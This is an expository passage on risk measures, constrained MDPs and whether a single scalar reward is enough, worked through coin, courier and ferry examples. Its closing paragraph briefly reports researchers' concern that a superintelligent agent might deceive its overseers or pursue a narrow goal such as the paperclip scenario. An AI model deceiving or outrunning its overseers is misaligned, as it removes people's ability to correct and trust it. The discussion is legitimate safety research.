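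As with Epstein–Zin preferences, the timing of news matters. If someone tossed all ten coins at once, the nested score would also be 3.8. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, treat this dependence on timing as legitimate. They show that a consistent measure depends only on the results and the timing of news exactly when each step's measure depends only on the distribution of what comes next. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), however, warns that the score is hard to interpret because it can also change with the order in which rewards arrive.

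A milder measure at each step reduces the compounding. Ruszczyński and Zhang study one that takes the worst result in each small sample of possible next states and averages it over many samples. With samples of two, each coin toss is worth ¼, because the worse draw is 1 only when both are heads. Ten coins are then worth 2.5. Their guarantee for learning a policy under this measure still weakens quickly as problems get longer, because the bound on the learner's losses includes the sample size raised to a power one less than the number of steps. For samples of two and twenty steps, that term exceeds 500,000.

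Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Their agents traded shares daily to offset the risk of a one-year option on several assets. The static CVaR agent limited risk better over the full year. The nested CVaR agent had lower risk over shorter periods, and its risk fell steadily as expiry approached, while the static agent's rose. A trader who answers only for the final result therefore has reason to prefer the static measure, while one who may have to justify or close the position at any time has reason to prefer the nested one.

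### Why only one family does both

The entropic measure is consistent and also describes the risk of the total. After each piece of news, the agent can replace the remaining gamble with its certainty equivalent C. By definition, e^(−λC) is the average of e^(−λG) given that news. Averaging over all possible news gives E[e^(−λG)] again, so measuring risk in stages gives the same answer as measuring it once. The coin example confirms this:

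| λ | Sure 4, before the toss | Gamble, before the toss | Sure 4, after tails | Gamble, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.93 | 12.15 | 4 | 5.22 |
| 0.5 | 5.39 | 4.74 | 4 | 3.35 |

At both times, the less cautious agent prefers the gamble and the more cautious agent prefers the sure 4. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts the entropic measure because of this consistency.

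In 2009 Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that a risk-averse agent's measure must be entropic, with the mean and the worst case as limits, if it meets five conditions. The measure must be time-consistent and depend only on the distribution of the total. Better results must never lower the score, a sure extra amount must raise it by exactly that amount, and every possible loss must count for something. Their proof used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) adds that the agent's risk aversion must stay constant for its entropic judgements to be consistent.

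*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) reaches the same family in a different way. It considers measures of how much money someone would have to add to a risky position to make its expected loss acceptable, where a loss function defines how bad each loss is. These measures are consistent only if the loss function is linear or exponential.

Requiring that doubling all the stakes doubles the score narrows the choice further. CVaR has this property, but the entropic measure does not. At λ = 0.1, a gamble on 10 or 2 is worth 5.22, but a gamble on 20 or 4 is worth 9.09 instead of 10.44. Shapiro and Li explain that, among the standard measures with this property, only the mean and the worst case are consistent and depend only on the distribution.

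Even ranking plans by their worst case allows a kind of reversal. Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 0 on tails and a choice between rewards of 5 and 3 on heads. The worst case is 0 whichever reward the plan chooses, so a plan to take the 3 is optimal before the toss but not after heads.

The assumption about sure extra amounts excludes even some agents that are time-consistent and rank plans only by the distribution of the total. One example is an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total, because its attitude to a gamble depends on how much it already has. Someone who wants consistency can use any expected utility of the total, provided they keep a record of the total. If they also want past gains to make no difference, the theorem leaves only the entropic family, which matches Marthe and colleagues' result about planning without such a record.

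Consistency alone is little reason to choose a plan. Shapiro and Li show that for almost any policy, one can construct step-by-step measures under which it stays optimal, provided no alternative always does better at some step. The construction compares the policy with each alternative only in cases where the policy does at least as well. In the coin example, one such measure would favour the gamble by considering only the cases where it pays 10, and another would favour the sure 4 by considering only those where the gamble pays 2. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that these measures depend on the chosen policy. Consistency therefore supports a plan only if there is an independent reason to accept the measure behind it.

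### Risk measures for endless learning

Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that neither static nor nested risk measures suit an agent that never stops learning. They say such an agent must be able to judge risk using a finite memory, and its behaviour must keep responding to new observations and to changes in its attitude to risk. They argue that a static measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date, while one without an end date needs infinite memory.

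The point about end dates is correct, but the one about memory is less convincing. An agent that measures the risk of its total doesn't need to store every observation. The running total can be enough, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method.

Rojas and Lee's argument against nested measures depends on their claim that if a measure is time-consistent, later observations can't influence how risky one option is relative to another. They call an agent inconsistent if it changes its mind about relative risk because of new information.

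A weather example shows why this is wrong. One option gives a reward of 1 if it rains, and the other always gives 0.6. The chance of rain is 50%, so an agent that maximises expected reward prefers the certain 0.6. In the morning, a dark sky would raise the chance to 90% and a clear sky would lower it to 10%, so the agent will switch to the rain option if the sky is dark. Yet expected reward is time-consistent, and Ruszczyński and Zhang give it as the simplest example of a nested measure. If Rojas and Lee's proof were sound, it would rule out expected reward too.

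Their own formal definition of consistency allows the switch, which responds to new information. Under the definition, an option that will score at least as high tomorrow in every event must score at least as high today. The rain option scores higher only under a dark sky, so the condition doesn't apply. The CVaR agent with the coin does violate the definition. It prefers the sure 4 after tails, and both plans yield 100 after heads, so the sure plan scores at least as high in every event. Yet the agent ranked that plan lower before the toss.

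Part of the objection still holds. A nested measure can use different levels of caution at different times or in different states, but the agent has to include them in its calculation from the start. If its attitude to risk changes in a way it didn't foresee, it may no longer accept its old plans. This doesn't settle whether a good agent's attitude should change in this way.

Rojas and Lee propose "ergodic risk measures" that an agent can estimate from a recent, finite stretch of experience and that don't enforce time consistency. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of single-step rewards. They tested it on an agent that could stay in a "red world", where rewards averaged −0.7 with little variation, or a "blue world", where they clustered equally around −1.0 and −0.2. The blue world has the higher mean, but its worst rewards are lower. When they changed α from 0.9 to 0.1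 halfway through training, the agent moved from blue to red. In a second test, it adapted when the rewards themselves changed.

These tests show that an agent can follow a moving target with this measure. They didn't include nested or static agents, so they don't show whether those agents would have failed.

The long-run CVaR of single-step rewards is also a limited basis for caution. Like average reward, it is the same whether a worker's unpaid days are scattered or come a thousand in a row, though only the unbroken stretch threatens starvation. For an agent that chooses its own policy, Rojas and Lee also make Boone and Tuynman's assumption, which excludes ruin.

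## Safety as a limit instead of a price

A penalty charges an agent for the harm it causes, so the agent can cause more harm whenever the gain covers the charge. A limit instead caps the harm and leaves the agent free to seek as much reward as it can below the cap. Researchers model limits with a constrained MDP, which has one reward to maximise and one or more other quantities whose expected totals must stay within stated bounds. If J_R is a policy's expected return, J_C its expected harm and c the cap, the problem is to

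maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c

### Driving fast or slowly

A courier can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns 10 and carries a 10% chance of an accident, while driving slowly earns 4 and carries no chance of one. Her employer allows an accident chance of at most 5%. If she drives fast with probability x, she earns 4 + 6x on average and has an accident with probability 0.1x, so x can be at most ½. The best permitted plan is to choose her speed by tossing a fair coin, which earns 7 on average.

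Suppose the employer drops the cap and charges her K for each accident instead. Driving fast is then worth 10 − 0.1K, and driving slowly is still worth 4.

| Penalty K | Fast | Coin toss | Slow | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Fast |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 | All tie |
| 80 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Slow |

She drives fast if the penalty is below 60 and slowly if it is above 60. At exactly 60, every mixture of the two ties, including always driving fast, which carries twice the permitted risk. So no penalty makes the coin toss the only best plan.

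*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes other ways limits change the problem. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but in a constrained MDP the best policy can depend on how likely each starting state is. For example, if the courier has a delivery on only half of all days and the cap is 5% per day, she can drive fast on every delivery. The best policy may also need to randomise, but with n limits, some best policy does so in at most n states.

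Randomising can be hard to defend, because people want to know why a website or a self-driving car did what it did. A courier who isn't allowed to toss a coin has to drive slowly on a single delivery, and earns 4 instead of 7. In larger problems it can be hard even to tell whether any deterministic policy that depends only on the state meets the limits. Eugene Feinberg proved that this question is NP-hard, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

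Over many deliveries, the courier could alternate between driving fast and slow without flipping a coin, if the state records how she drove last time. A designer could then write a reward that makes alternating the best plan, but would have to work out that plan first.

The cap has the same time-consistency problem as CVaR. Once the coin has landed on "fast", the courier faces a 10% risk, which is over the cap. If she applied the cap again, she would have to toss again, and would keep tossing until the coin landed on "slow". She can follow the best permitted plan only if she applies the cap once, before the toss.

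### What Lagrange multipliers achieve

The usual tool for problems with limits is the Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that charges for harm above the cap and gives credit for harm below it. The courier's score becomes

L(x, λ) = 4 + 6x + λ(0.05 − 0.1x)

| Plan | λ = 0 | λ = 60 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Coin toss | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fast | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose an opponent sees the courier's plan and then sets λ to make her score as low as possible. If she drives slowly, the opponent sets λ to 0 and she scores 4. If she drives fast, the opponent can lower her score without bound by raising λ. The coin toss scores 7 whatever λ is, so it is her best plan.

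The right multiplier, 60, gives the correct value of the best permitted plan. It is also the rate at which loosening the cap adds reward. Raising the cap from 5% to 6% would let her drive fast 60% of the time and earn 7.6, a gain of 60 × 0.01 = 0.6.

But setting the multiplier λ to 60 does not determine the courier's choice, since all three plans then score 7. Szepesvári calls it a fallacy that the right multipliers turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. He compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. Against someone who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins equally often, but only the equal mixture gives the opponent nothing to exploit. A fixed penalty does work when a deterministic plan that is best under that penalty also meets the limit. If the cap were 10%, for example, any penalty below 60 would lead the courier to drive fast, as she should.

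Learning algorithms often adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the cap and lowering it when the agent is below the cap. A courier who responded at once to the current penalty would switch between fast and slow each time the penalty crossed 60. Szepesvári recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, so that the penalty stays up to date as the policy changes. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, and only the quantity that changed slowly settled. When that was the multiplier, as in most of the published methods he discusses, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. His own version worked, but it oscillated and converged slowly even in this simple problem, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works in general.

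### Rewards that change during learning

*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) uses a changing reward for a wider class of goals. It describes a policy by the share of time the policy spends on each action in each state. With an ordinary reward, the goal is to maximise a sum of these shares with fixed weights. In a convex MDP, the goal is instead to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the shares. Constrained MDPs are one example, and others include imitating a demonstrator and visiting all parts of an environment evenly. The paper shows that no fixed Markov reward captures such goals in general.

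The method is a game in which one player sets a reward, the other learns a policy that does well under it, and the two steps repeat.

Suppose a robot should divide its time equally between two rooms. If x is the share of time in room A, the goal is to minimise (x − ½)². After several rounds in which the robot has averaged 0.6, the slope is 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. In a simple version of the method, the next round's reward subtracts 0.2 for each unit of time in room A, so the robot goes to room B. If its average drops below ½, time in room A starts to earn more reward than time in room B. The robot may spend all of each round in a single room, but its average over all rounds approaches ½. To reproduce that average later, it can pick one of its learned policies at random and keep to it.

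This method finds the best plan but not the goal's ordering of policies, because no single round's reward ranks policies as the goal does. The designer also has to supply the convex function, which, unlike any of the temporary rewards, describes what the designer wants.

### Whether to give up the limit or the axiom

A limit can also break two of the expected utility axioms. Testing this requires a ranking of all plans, including those that exceed the limit. Skalse and Abate rank every plan within the limit above every plan that exceeds it. They order the plans within the limit by reward and the rest from least to most harmful.

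Under this rule, driving slowly ranks above driving fast. Independence requires the same order after each plan is mixed with an equal chance of driving slowly. Mixing slow with slow still earns 4, but mixing fast with slow gives the coin toss, which earns 7 and meets the cap, so the order reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a plan breaks the limit on its own but meets it when mixed with a safer one.

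Continuity fails too. The coin toss ranks above driving slowly, which ranks above driving fast, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and driving fast to be exactly as good as driving slowly. No such mixture exists, because the coin toss already reaches the 5% cap, and adding any chance of driving fast breaks the cap and puts the mixture below driving slowly.

A defender of the axioms can say that the limit is at fault. The courier drives slowly on tails under either plan, so the plans differ only if the coin lands heads. She then faces a straight choice between fast and slow, and she ranks slow higher. The limit lets her drive fast on heads only because she would have driven slowly on tails, but that doesn't protect a pedestrian she meets when the coin has landed heads. A plan's rank also drops suddenly once its risk exceeds the limit, so a plan with a 5.1% risk that earns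 7.06 ranks below a perfectly safe plan that earns nothing.

The limit is easier to defend as a budget for accidents. An employer with 1,000 deliveries a day may accept an average of 50 accidents a day, regardless of how they are distributed. People also set caps when they can't agree on how much benefit would justify a given harm, or when the harm falls on people who never accepted the tradeoff. The axioms describe one chooser's preferences among gambles, and it isn't obvious that they should apply to duties to other people. But someone who defends a cap in this way is no longer using it to measure how good each outcome is.

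Bowling and colleagues conclude from this that constrained MDPs don't always fit their account of goals, whereas Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems that start with limits.

A limit on each action avoids the conflict with the axioms. If the employer forbids any action with a risk above 5%, the courier must drive slowly, and the remaining actions form an ordinary MDP. Engineers can enforce such a rule with what Szepesvári calls a safety filter, which changes unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The hard part is then designing the filter. Limits on single actions also don't control the total risk, since twenty deliveries, each with a 5% risk of an accident, together carry a 64% chance of at least one.

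### When several rewards reduce to one

Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate covers far more than caps. Suppose a designer has k Markov rewards, R₁ to R_k, and a rule that ranks policies using only their expected returns, J₁ to J_k. If any single Markov reward produces the same policy ordering, then so does a sum with fixed weights:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

The states, actions, transition chances, starting chances and discount factor stay the same throughout.

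The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two policies with the same J₁ to J_k must tie under the rule, so the single reward must also give them equal values. A linear quantity that can't change while k other linear quantities stay the same is a weighted sum of those k. Skalse and Abate compare the result with a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

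The courier's cap fails this test. As x rises from 0 to 1, the score under any fixed weighting of earnings and accidents steadily rises, steadily falls or stays level. Under the cap, the plan's rank rises until x reaches ½ and then drops. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can express a limit only in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets it.

**Strict priority.** The safety-first rule from earlier, under which reward only breaks ties, fails the test too. Give the courier a third option, a scenic route that earns 3 with no risk. She should prefer the slow route to the scenic one, but prefer the scenic one to any plan that ever involves driving fast. Now consider driving fast once in n deliveries, chosen at random, and slowly otherwise. A penalty puts the scenic route ahead of this plan only if

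K > 10n + 60

Since n can be any number, no finite penalty is large enough. The earlier example of this rule needed a series of environments with smaller and smaller risks to show that every penalty fails. Here one known environment is enough, because random policies provide the small risks. A penalty above 60 still makes driving slowly the best plan, so only the ranking of the other plans fails.

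**Worst-objective rules.** Another rule ranks each policy by its lowest expected return. Suppose a van serves two districts and makes two deliveries, each worth 1 to the district that receives it. The dispatcher wants the worse-off district to do as well as possible.

| Plan | Lower of the two expected totals | Expected value of the lower total |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery to each district | 1 | 1 |
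| A coin toss before each delivery | 1 | 0.5 |
| One coin toss for both deliveries | 1 | 0 |
| Both to the north | 0 | 0 |

The middle column follows the rule that Skalse and Abate study, and no fixed weights reproduce it. With equal weights, every plan ties, including sending both deliveries north. With unequal weights, the best plan sends everything to the district with the larger weight.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley stress the difference between these two columns in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The last column gives each history a value and then averages those values, so an ordinary reward can reproduce it if the state records what each district has received. The middle column averages the histories first and then values the result. A better record doesn't help there, because the value depends on the average across histories, which no single history contains. The choice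 between the columns is also a moral one. Under the middle column, tossing one coin to decide which district gets both deliveries is as good as serving both districts, although the toss always leaves one district with nothing.

Even when a record is enough, Vamplew and colleagues expect practical problems. They consider an agent that must reach a threshold on one objective while maximising another. Its total on the first objective may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so they would reward the agent only at the end of the run, which slows learning. Rewarding it at each step for the change in its score, as in the earlier treatment of risk aversion, would give faster feedback, but the agent would still need the larger state.

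### Keeping a way back

A different kind of safety rule concerns what an agent could do, such as the earlier requirement that it always be able to return to the start. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, the philosophers' word for facts about what is possible or necessary. They write the reward for a modal task as

R◇(s, a, τ)

where τ is the environment's transition function. The reward for the same step can therefore change if the environment offers different ways out.

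In a single known environment, τ is fixed, so the designer can compute R◇ for every state and action and write the results down as an ordinary reward.

This stops working when τ can vary. Suppose a traveller can stay in a harbour or take a ferry to an island. Each step on the island is worth 1 if there is a ferry back and −1 if there isn't, and staying in the harbour is worth 0. A policy of sailing to the island and settling there for good is better than one of never leaving the harbour if the ferry runs both ways, and worse if it runs only outwards. But the settler never tries to go back, so the sequence of states and actions is the same in both cases. An ordinary reward therefore gives the settler the same return in both, and can't rank the two policies correctly in both environments.

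The value placed on the ferry also differs from the option value of the undammed valley. Someone certain never to leave the island would collect no extra reward from a return ferry, but the modal task still counts the ability to take it.

Skalse and Abate point out that even in one known environment, it would be laborious for the designer to list every state from which the agent can return. They also argue that modal rules may transfer better from a simulator to the real world. An agent that learned only to avoid unsafe states may go right up to the edge of one, where a small error in the simulator could matter a great deal. It would have some margin if it had learned to avoid states from which danger is close.

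A supporter of ordinary rewards can enlarge the state again so that it records whether the ferry runs both ways. One Markov reward then covers both environments. This adds only one fact to the state, but in a large environment the agent would need a record of which states it can reach from which others. It would have to learn most of that by exploring, and it might take a one-way ferry in the process.

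### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have disagreed about these questions. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents need a separate reward for each objective. They quote Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. According to Vamplew and colleagues, Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, said after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

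By Theorem 1, the remark about weighted combinations is correct, but a Markov reward can represent only weighted combinations unless the state is enlarged. The claim about risk also requires a larger state, because no Markov reward on the original state represents the usual risk-averse utilities.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that some good compromises are not the best plan under any weights. For example, suppose a medium speed that earns 6 with a 5% risk replaces the courier's scenic route. If she may not toss a coin to choose her speed, medium is the best plan within the cap. But it beats slow only if the penalty is below 40 and beats fast only if the penalty is above 80, so no penalty leads her to choose it. The argument depends on the ban on coins, because a coin toss between fast and slow has the same 5% risk and earns 7 on average. A courier who may randomise therefore has no reason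 to choose medium.

Silver and colleagues also argue that solving the general problem solves its special cases, and they count learning from several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one item. They are right about the definitions, but that doesn't show that a longer list is ever necessary.

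Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. They observe that animals have many drives and that the brain changes how it weighs them, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. A single reward can also value food more when the animal is hungry, provided the state includes hunger. They also accept that evolution, which selects only for reproductive success, has produced animals with several internal rewards. A supporter of Silver and colleagues can argue from this that one overall measure is enough to produce the others. Vamplew and colleagues answer that engineers who already know which objectives matter should build them in directly, but this is a point about good design and doesn't refute the original hypothesis.

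The best argument for a single reward is that an agent must eventually choose. If its choices satisfy the expected utility axioms, one number is enough to describe them. Otherwise, the agent may reverse its plans, as the courier does when she reapplies the cap. The agents that Vamplew and colleagues favour also use a utility function to turn their several rewards into a decision, but they do this internally, after learning about each objective separately.

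Keeping the rewards separate helps when people are unsure of the trade-offs or may change their minds. An agent that has learned policies for a range of trade-offs can switch between them as soon as its users' priorities change, while one trained only on a combined reward has to learn again. An agent with separate rewards can also explain its choices better, for instance by reporting that a detour added a few seconds and halved the chance of a collision. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and ask a person or shut down. However, agents with separate objectives generally need more computation, and researchers have spent much less time improving them.

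Vamplew and colleagues' other main concern is safety. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent given a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might develop wide-ranging abilities, such as using tools, persuading people to help and founding a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They would add rewards for safety and ethics alongside the main one. That helps with harms the designers think of, but the agent gives no weight to harms they leave out, whether or not it combines its rewards. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people overseeing it, or reason in ways they can't follow, even if it keeps its objectives separate.
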